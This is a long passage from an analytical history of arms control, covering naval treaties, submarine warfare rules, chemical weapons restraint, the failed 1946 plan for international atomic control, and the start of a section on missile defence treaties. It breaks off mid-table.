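Historians usually give the ratio for capital ships as 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, although the tonnages for France and Italy work out at about 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan had six months to disable the ships they were giving up and eighteen months to finish disposing of them.

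The same three powers promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The promise covered the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii. It made a smaller fleet easier for Japan to accept, because an American fleet fighting near Japan would have had no strong bases close by.

The treaty left large gaps. It limited each cruiser, destroyer or submarine to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon began building cruisers close to those limits. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the carrier limit, because the treaty defined carriers as larger ships.

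The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was designed to limit capital ships, the leading naval weapon of the time, but it also helped its members build aircraft carriers, which succeeded them. It let each power turn two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

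A conference in Geneva failed to limit the smaller ships in 1927, but the powers tried again in London in 1930. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval history website NavWeaps, also closed the gap for small carriers by redefining a carrier as a ship of any size designed to carry aircraft. It extended the pause in building battleships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy, and limited most submarines to 2,000 tons each.

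The London treaty also required Britain to give up five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. Each country could keep one of these ships, partly disarmed, for training. Japan kept the *Hiei* and, after the treaties ended, spent about three years rebuilding it for battle, so expanding a fleet beyond the old limits was slow even for a state that already had the hull.

### Spies, money and Japanese politics

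Coe and Vaynman argue that the limits on battleships worked because navies could check them without inspectors. Shipyards built these enormous ships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers would notice a violation long before the ship was ready. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. It expected spies to notice a large excess in tonnage, though they could miss a small one.

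The failure to limit armies and air forces in the same years supports this argument. The Americans ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could tell the civilian aircraft industry from the military one. Inspectors could have helped, and even France admitted that they had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if the shortage became known, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans worried that Japan would learn about their defences in the Philippines through inspections.

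The argument explains less well what the Washington treaty left out. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to hear quickly if another country began building "a battleship or a submarine", yet the treaty did not limit the number of submarines. Nor did it limit the number of cruisers, which were also hard to hide. Being able to count a weapon may have been necessary for limiting it, but it was clearly not enough.

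The naval treaties required members to tell one another when they began and finished a replacement ship, and to report its displacement, length, beam and draught. Coe and Vaynman also write that the treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring, but such reports count as cooperation in their own model. The reports were much less intrusive than inspections, so this changes the argument only slightly.

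Cost is another explanation. In the treaty's preamble, the signatories promised to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament". According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared that a naval race would damage their economy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a deal would limit the American fleet as well as Japan's. Cost explains why governments wanted a deal, but not why they limited warships in particular, since armies and aircraft were expensive too. Cost is also hard to separate from ease of checking, because a battleship's size made it both expensive and easy to see.

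In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, told the Americans in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito also denied that Japan planned to enlarge its navy.

He offered to discard half the Japanese navy in return for a common upper limit, according to *Japan to Act*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Half of Japan's allowance for capital ships was 157,500 tons. A common limit at that level would have required the United States to give up 70% of its own allowance, a larger share than Japan would have given up.

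Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Japan and Germany. Katō's argument for the treaty still held in 1934, but his side had lost influence in Tokyo. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings" at Japan's decision, which naval authorities announced by wireless to squadrons and bases. Military advantage doesn't explain the decision well, because the United States had far more industry than Japan and ending the treaty freed it to build as many ships as it liked. Verification doesn't explain it either, since battleships were as easy to count in 1934 as in 1922.

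Relations in the Pacific had already broken down. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Cordell Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, regretted Japan's notice that it would leave the naval treaty but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. According to a telegram in the State Department files, Japan had a legal right to leave and had acted illegally only in violating the Nine Power Treaty, a 1922 agreement to respect China's independence. Japan had seized Manchuria from China in 1931.

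Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that could adjust to Japan's absence. It lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any member of the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The war that began in 1939 ended the treaty.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States abandoned its building programme and accepted equality with Britain, although it could probably have built the largest fleet in the world. American leaders expected battleships to matter and faced a serious rival in Japan, yet they kept to the limit for as long as it lasted. This is close to the strongest possible evidence against the view that advantage defeats restraint. Supporters of that view can reply that no state gave up the battleship, and Trager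 makes a related claim, that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The treaty did leave the strongest navies at the top, but it also limited the fleet the United States could build.

### The submarine and the merchant ship

At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. The delegates voted it down, partly because many thought submarines would only help small countries defend their coasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a survey of weapons bans since ancient times, notes that nobody foresaw how important submarines would become within a few decades.

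The existing law of naval warfare applied to submarines, although it had been written for surface warships. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship and search it. If the cargo was contraband, the warship's captain could seize it or the ship, and in some circumstances sink the ship after getting the crew to safety. Under instructions quoted in a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article, captains were also to save passengers' belongings and the mail where they could.

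A cruiser could do all this because few merchant ships could hurt it. A submarine was safe only while hidden. To follow the rule it had to surface and give a warning, and on the surface it was slow and a single gun or a ramming could sink it. It also had too few sailors to put a crew aboard a captured ship and no room for the people from a sunk one.

Armed merchant ships made this much worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one merchant ship in ten has a hidden gun, and that half of these sink the submarine that stops them. Each stop then carries a 5% risk of being sunk, and the submarine has less than an even chance of surviving fourteen stops. A few armed ships can endanger all the others, because the submarine's captain cannot tell which ones have guns.

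Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, told Parliament that the guns were only for defence against armed enemy merchant ships. But the Admiralty instructed merchant captains to open fire on a submarine that was clearly pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had not yet attacked.

German submarines mostly followed the rule in the first months of the war. The restraint then collapsed in stages:

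- November 1914: Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area and in effect blockaded Germany.
- February 1915: Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused.
- May 1915: a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American.
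- August 1915: after further American protests, Germany ordered its captains to warn passenger ships and let those on board reach safety. Attacks fell for the rest of the year.
- January 1917: Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April.

For almost two years Germany adjusted its conduct to avoid war with the United States, so the rule had some effect as long as a powerful neutral country backed it. Germany abandoned the rule when it decided that cutting off Britain's supplies was worth an American declaration of war.

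After the war Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused. A ban suited Britain much better than France because Britain had the larger surface fleet and depended on imports. The powers instead restated the old rule in a 1922 treaty, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which submarines were "not under any circumstances exempt" from it. That treaty never came into force because France did not ratify it, but the London treaty of 1930 repeated the rule with no time limit.

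When the rest of the London treaty expired in 1936, governments confirmed the rule in a separate document. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* (1936) lists 53 parties to the document and records it as still in force. Germany joined in 1936. American officials had written in 1915 that submarines could not in practice stop merchant ships and still protect the people on board, and none of these texts solved that problem. The rule did not count lifeboats as a place of safety unless the weather was good and land or another ship was near.

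The rule against attacking merchant ships without warning broke down faster in the Second World War than in the First. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German ships and submarines to follow it. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and ships with radios could report a submarine's position to the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship, including any that used its radio when stopped. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, although the United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely over the same practice.

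In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal ruled on the case of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. The judges did not convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. But they held that the 1936 rules were still law and that he had broken them by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering his captains not to rescue survivors. They sentenced him to ten years in prison for other crimes but added nothing for these violations, because his enemies had done much the same. Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that American submarines fought without restriction in the Pacific from the first day of the war there.

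Verification had little to do with this failure, because a sunk merchant ship was hard to overlook. The rule took away most of the submarine's value against trade, so the advantage view would predict its failure. The rule also burdened Germany more than Britain. When Britain gave up battleships in 1922, its rivals made cuts too, but the submarine rule required Germany to give up its best weapon against British trade while Britain kept its blockade. Fixing the rule would have meant compensating Germany, for example by easing the blockade, and the two sides could not agree on that during the war.

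### Gas from The Hague to Geneva

The 1899 conference adopted a declaration against projectiles that spread poisonous gas. The declaration did not cover other ways of releasing gas, because nobody had yet used gas in a modern war and the delegates had to guess how armies would deliver it.

France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas blew away in the open air. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops in October, without effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the cold kept the gas from spreading. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and opened a gap in the line. German soldiers were reluctant to follow the cloud, so the army made little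 use of the gap.

Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles and that it had used cylinders. That was true at Ypres, but Germany had fired gas shells earlier. Britain responded with chlorine at Loos a few months later, and some of it blew back over British troops. Both sides then moved to gas shells, which the declaration plainly banned, and had fired about 66 million by the end of the war.

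A precisely worded declaration had given Germany an excuse to use gas, but better wording would probably not have stopped it. By the spring of 1915 every army was looking for a way out of the trenches, and Germany hoped gas would provide one, although nobody yet knew how well it would work. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. Scharre and Lamberth think false newspaper reports about a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear.

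Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and few troops with protective equipment died from it. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The protocol did not ban making or storing gas. Many states also declared when they ratified it that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so in practice they had promised only not to start a gas war.

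### Why armies held back

Italy broke the protocol in 1935–36, when its aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians in Ethiopia, which was also a party. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. Scharre and Lamberth report only a few isolated uses in Europe, by German and Polish troops in Poland, some of them possibly accidental or unauthorised. Yet Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

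Deterrence fits this pattern well. Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it, while the great powers in Europe faced enemies who could. But Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers also had little protection against gas, which made it more effective against them. These two wars therefore cannot show whether the great powers held back because they feared retaliation or because gas worked poorly against a well-equipped army.

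The low military value of gas helps explain why armies did not use it in battle. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use explosives against troops on the beaches because it thought explosives would work better than gas. It intended to keep gas for occupied ports, where dockworkers would have less protection. But gas did have some value in battle. Soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot badly, so an army could benefit just by forcing the enemy to wear them.

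The bombing of cities is a better test of why states didn't use gas, because gas would have been most effective against civilians. The Italian air strategist Giulio Douhet had recommended dropping it on cities together with explosives. By late 1940 Britain and Germany were deliberately killing each other's civilians, but neither dropped gas on the other's cities. Fear of retaliation can explain this restraint more easily than low military value can.

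Moral aversion explains less of the restraint in using gas. People have condemned poison as a weapon since ancient times, and the 1922 treaty described gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". But Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers while keeping gas off the battlefield, so moral scruples can hardly account for its restraint. Scruples also didn't stop Italy and Japan from using gas, or British planners from preparing to use it against a German landing.

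The Pacific war provides the best evidence that moral aversion kept states from using gas. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and by 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against American cities. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and the Americans kept that promise even when they suffered heavy casualties fighting Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. The evidence is mixed, however, because American planners considered using gas in an invasion of Japan and the war ended before they had to decide.

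Deterrence can also fail after an accident. Britain and Germany could retaliate against bombing too, and at first both tried to keep their bombers away from each other's civilians. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German aircraft got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the restraint ended.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Rivals who cannot negotiate need a limit so obvious that each can expect the other to recognise it. "No gas" was such a limit, but "no civilians" depended on where the bombs landed, and bombers in 1940 could not aim well enough to respect it. Governments could also keep gas in storage under central control, whereas bombers flew every night and any crew might make a mistake.

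Fear of retaliation best explains why the warring states in Europe refrained from using gas in battle during the Second World War. Gas also had little military value, so they were less tempted to risk retaliation, and the clear distinction between using gas and not using it made an accidental gas war less likely.

### A wider survey of bans

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient India to the present. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems when deciding whether they want a limit. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, if states can comply with it and see whether others do, and if only a few states need to take part. Its legal status seems to make little difference.

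Many of the bans that lasted covered weapons of modest value. Of the three new weapons that states banned in 1899, only expanding bullets stayed largely out of battle. These bullets spread out in the body and cause larger wounds. Police forces use them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, but ordinary bullets work well enough for armies.

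The 1995 ban on blinding lasers follows the same pattern. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which no army had deployed, although many countries could have built them. An army that obeys it gives up little, because it can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which can also take a soldier out of a fight. The ban has held without inspections, but it shows little about whether states would give up a weapon they considered decisive.

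Japan's retreat from firearms is a more surprising case, since guns were plainly effective. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa family took control of Japan in 1603, the new government moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they made guns, and bought very few. Guns remained militarily unimportant there for about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan had almost no foreign enemies in that time. Henry VIII of England restricted guns in 1523 but dropped the policy twenty years later when he went to war with France. A state can give up a valuable weapon more easily when no rival is likely to use it, which favours the view that politics comes first.

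Total bans have also lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. A 1980 agreement allowed land mines but required armies to keep them away from civilians. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and many governments decided to ban mines that target people. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked where the rules on attacking merchant ships failed.

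That suggestion is hard to test, because states may accept total bans mainly on weapons they value less. France, for example, rejected a ban on submarines because it wanted them. A weapon's low value could therefore explain both why states agreed to a total ban and why the ban held. Scharre and Lamberth also knew how each ban had turned out when they judged how useful the weapon was. Their survey supports the view that low value helps a ban survive, but it can't isolate the effect of a ban's wording.

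### How the four views score

| View | Battleships | Submarines | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage defeats restraint | Weak: rivals limited a weapon they prized | Strong: obeying the rule removed the weapon's main advantage | Partial: explains 1915 and Ethiopia, but not the restraint over cities |
| Verification is the obstacle | Strong on which arms states limited, weak on Japan's exit | Weak: violations were obvious | Partial: states could see any large use, but seeing it did not prevent it in 1915 |
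| Politics comes first | Strong on Japan's exit | Partial: American pressure delayed the collapse | Weak: bitter enemies held back |
| Good design helps | Partial: members closed gaps but could not keep Japan in | Partial: the rule did not suit the weapon, but a better one needed a wider bargain | Partial: a clear line helped once both sides feared retaliation |

The advantage view explains submarines best and battleships worst, so whether a limit lasts depends not only on the weapon's value but also on who gives up the advantage. The battleship treaty cut every major fleet, and a government that used gas in Europe would have faced gas in return. The submarine rule weakened Germany's attack on trade without weakening Britain's blockade. When their rivals gave up something comparable, states kept limits even on weapons they expected to matter. Japan left the naval treaty once its leaders no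 longer considered the exchange fair.

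## The failed plan for international atomic control, 1945–1949

The powers that signed the Washington treaty in 1922 all had battleships to give up, but in 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, so no rival could offer a matching concession. Within a year of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government nevertheless proposed to give up its bombs and hand its atomic plants to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

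American officials disagreed about how long their atomic monopoly would last. In September 1944, senior science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, usually said twenty years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government had to decide what to propose there.

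### Owning the dangerous plants

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the job to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others how atomic energy worked and wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why the consultants unanimously gave up the obvious idea they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. Fuel for power stations and material for bombs come from the same mines and largely the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff as well as read meters. Able scientists would not want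 such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new kind of plant. Governments would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control all uranium and thorium, own and run the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. States could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. If anyone but the Authority opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light", whatever they meant to do with the ore.

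Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so the plan used the law to make inspection easier. Inspectors would only have to find a forbidden plant, without working out its purpose. They would still need access to the countryside to look for mines, but the consultants hoped to narrow the search as geologists ruled out regions. The consultants also thought no state could hide the whole chain of large plants between a mine and a bomb.

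The authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others could respond with the plants on theirs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, estimated that another country would need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have shortened the time a country needed to make a bomb, but a seizure would have been obvious on the first day, leaving almost all of that time for a response.

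A weaker part of the design was "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants wanted to let states run power reactors on denatured fuel. They admitted that a state could remove the added material with enough effort, but thought that turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Groves had gathered a group of leading scientists to review the claim, according to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe call the consultants' reliance on denaturing misguided.

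### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and presented his own version on 14 June 1946.

The consultants had relied on early warning and left other states to decide how to react. In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as seizing a plant or possessing bomb material. He also wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto in such cases, because a bomb might be ready before they finished debating. He gave the authority less control over mining than the consultants had, which Zaidi and Dafoe interpret as a concession to private industry.

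Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the fight over the veto was pointless because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, however the Security Council voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value. It may have had more political value, because without it the United States and its allies, who had a majority on the council, could have approved an attack on the Soviet Union in the name of the United Nations. Baruch had also stressed the veto issue so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

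Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) counts this condition among Baruch's changes to the earlier plan, but Soviet leaders would have taken much the same risk under that plan by accepting controls while the United States still had bombs. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also made control of raw materials the authority's first task and assured American readers that their country would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway.

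### Who goes first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). They would discuss how to check compliance only after the ban was in force (*international control*, an American government history from OSTI). The Security Council would keep its veto.

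The American ambassador in Moscow called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that thirty countries had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, yet the major states had kept large stocks of gas (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*). The comparison was poor because the protocol had banned only the use of gas.

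Each plan left the other side exposed for longer.

| Stage | Most exposed under the American plan | Most exposed under the Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The United States, which reveals some theory that might save a rival up to a year | Neither side |
| First steps | The Soviet Union, which lets in surveyors while the United States can still make bombs | The United States, which destroys its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union is building |
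| Transition | The Soviet Union, whose plants become known while American bombs remain | Both: the United States cannot check compliance, and the Soviet Union faces a rival that knows how to rebuild |
| Full operation | All states, since any host could seize the authority's plants | All states, since a permanent member could cheat and veto punishment |

Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

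The American sacrifice looks smaller in hindsight, because the United States had only about seven bombs in 1946 and could have rebuilt a few fairly quickly. The number was so secret that one group of military planners assumed the country needed 196 bombs and could have them. The Soviet Union, however, could not have hidden a plant again once foreigners had mapped it, and the United States could not have taken back any know-how it shared.

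A fairer sequence was possible in theory. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the surveyors arrived and destroyed some of its stock each time they finished a region. But such an exchange is hard to divide into equal steps, because knowing the location of one vital plant might be enough to plan an attack.

American politics also discouraged experiments with the order of the stages. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan that would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. When James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back. The resolution that created the commission then called for separate stages, each meant to build confidence before the next began. The consultants had left most of the sequence to diplomats because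 they thought it affected whether states would accept the plan but not whether the plan would work. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) faults American policy for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

Stalin followed the talks closely. On 27 October 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sent him a proposal linking atomic control to a general arms reduction, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Eleven days later Molotov suggested adding an international control body set up by the Security Council. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of these cables, notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

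Baruch pressed for a decision. On 5 December he submitted a text that kept the ban on using the veto to protect violators, and Gromyko sent it to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). The commission adopted its report on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *1946*). The vote isolated the Soviet Union but brought control no closer, because the plan needed a treaty and could not work without Soviet consent. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947.

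The Soviet Union made new proposals in June 1947, according to a government chronology reproduced by ICAAD. A 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records a later Soviet complaint that the Americans had insisted on inspection, then decided it was not so important once a Soviet plan included it. The complaint was partly fair, since the American ambassador had called inspection the basic issue. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report had said from the start that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough.

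In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about a year later than Bush and Conant's longest estimate and some sixteen years earlier than Groves's. The members suspended their talks that November.

### Shallow support and closed information

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each strong enough to prevent an agreement. A single failed negotiation cannot show exactly how much each one contributed, but the dates and documents help separate them.

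American support for international control was broad but weak. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that, if atomic weapons were to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Two months later he signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal report. He was not necessarily being dishonest, because he had said he would accept an enforceable world agreement, though he doubted one was possible. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, and his administration continued the talks mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe describe such support as "tenuous and cynical".

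Many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States was sending its soldiers home and could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected their monopoly to last. Groves's forecast rested partly on a secret Allied effort to buy up uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97% of the world's output. Bush, Conant and others made more accurate forecasts, but secrecy rules prevented them from challenging him effectively. Secrecy therefore made the American lead look more durable than it was, which weakened the case for trading it for international control. The public was more realistic about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1945, 90% of Americans thought that other countries would soon build a bomb, though about 70% did not want to share the secret.

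The scientists had more influence on the plan than on the decision to pursue it. They could explain the physics and had great prestige, but nobody in Truman's inner circle was a scientist. Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting. When Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective way to respond.

### Stalin's choice

There is strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb regardless. Historians think he was fully committed to building one from August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic ...", and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The evidence does not settle whether a more convincing American offer might have changed Stalin's mind, though he showed little fear of an arms race and thought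 he could catch up.

Stalin also had good reason to fear inspectors. By January 1946 American planners had drawn up a list of 17 Soviet cities as targets, and in the following years some generals and writers called for an attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country, and a survey of Soviet uranium and atomic plants would have supplied much of the information they lacked. This made the transparency–security trade-off unusually severe, and the American plan would have eased it only in its final stage, once the bombs were gone.

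The quarrels of 1945 and 1946 over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made an agreement on atomic control harder to reach. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced American support for sharing control. But mistrust can explain Stalin's decision to build a bomb only if it was already strong while the Soviet Union and the United States were still allies. It better explains why American leaders gave up on an agreement so quickly.

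Of these causes, Stalin's determination comes closest to being enough to explain the plan's failure by itself. The American refusal to disarm first would also have blocked the Soviet version. The episode therefore only weakly supports the idea that a leading state will trade away its lead. The United States formally offered to do so, but it would have kept its advantage until the last stage, and its leaders soon stopped expecting the Soviet Union to accept.

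Fearon's bargaining model also implies a danger that the United States would attack before its advantage shrank. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to impose international control. But the United States did not attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and the American public was tired of war. Groves's overconfidence may also have helped prevent an attack, since leaders who expect a long monopoly have less reason to strike early.

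### A weaker agency and an unequal treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing some nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. His speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the 1946 plan, an international authority would have owned the dangerous plants. The IAEA instead mainly promoted and checked the peaceful use of plants that states owned. By then, as Summerscales notes, prospectors had found that uranium was more common than people had believed, so owning every mine was no longer practical.

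Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised these three and the two superpowers as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Its other members promised to accept IAEA inspections and not to acquire the bomb, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

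Governments could agree to this partly because it did not require the strongest states to give up anything at once. However, the delay left far more weapons to dismantle and more governments to satisfy. In 1946 one state had a handful of bombs, and by the 1980s the superpowers had built well over 50,000 weapons. Acting early, though, would have required the United States to give up a monopoly while its rivals gave up only the possibility of building bombs, and the plan relied on guesses about denaturing and the scarcity of uranium that turned out to be wrong.

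The best chance for international control may have come before 1946. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control. Neither side had a bomb then, so neither would have had to disarm first. Churchill said Bohr was close to committing a crime. Stalin might have refused anyway, and a treaty on an untested weapon would have rested on even less knowledge than one negotiated in 1946.

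The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 called inspection of national nuclear plants hopeless as the main safeguard, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on it. Iraq's hidden programme and North Korea's bomb show that the concern was reasonable. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. Inspections have worked better than the report predicted among states that did not badly want the bomb, but in 1946 both superpowers badly wanted it.

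## Missile defence and the nuclear arms treaties, 1972–2026

By the late 1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, so unlike in 1946, each had something to give up. From 1972 they signed a series of treaties limiting their long-range missiles and the defences against them. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. New weapons and bad relations both helped to end the series, and the dates of tests, disputes and withdrawals give some indication of how much each mattered.

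### Why a shield threatens limits on missiles

Nuclear deterrence keeps either side from attacking because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. A missile defence could help a state that struck first, even though it looks harmless compared with the weapons themselves.

Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit under New START, and an American first strike destroys 90% of them. Suppose also that each American interceptor, a missile or satellite that destroys incoming warheads, works 70% of the time. Both percentages are invented.

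| Interceptors | How the United States fires them | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 155 |
| 100 | One at each of 100 warheads | 55 + 30 = 85 |
| 310 | Two at each of 155 warheads | 155 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 14 |

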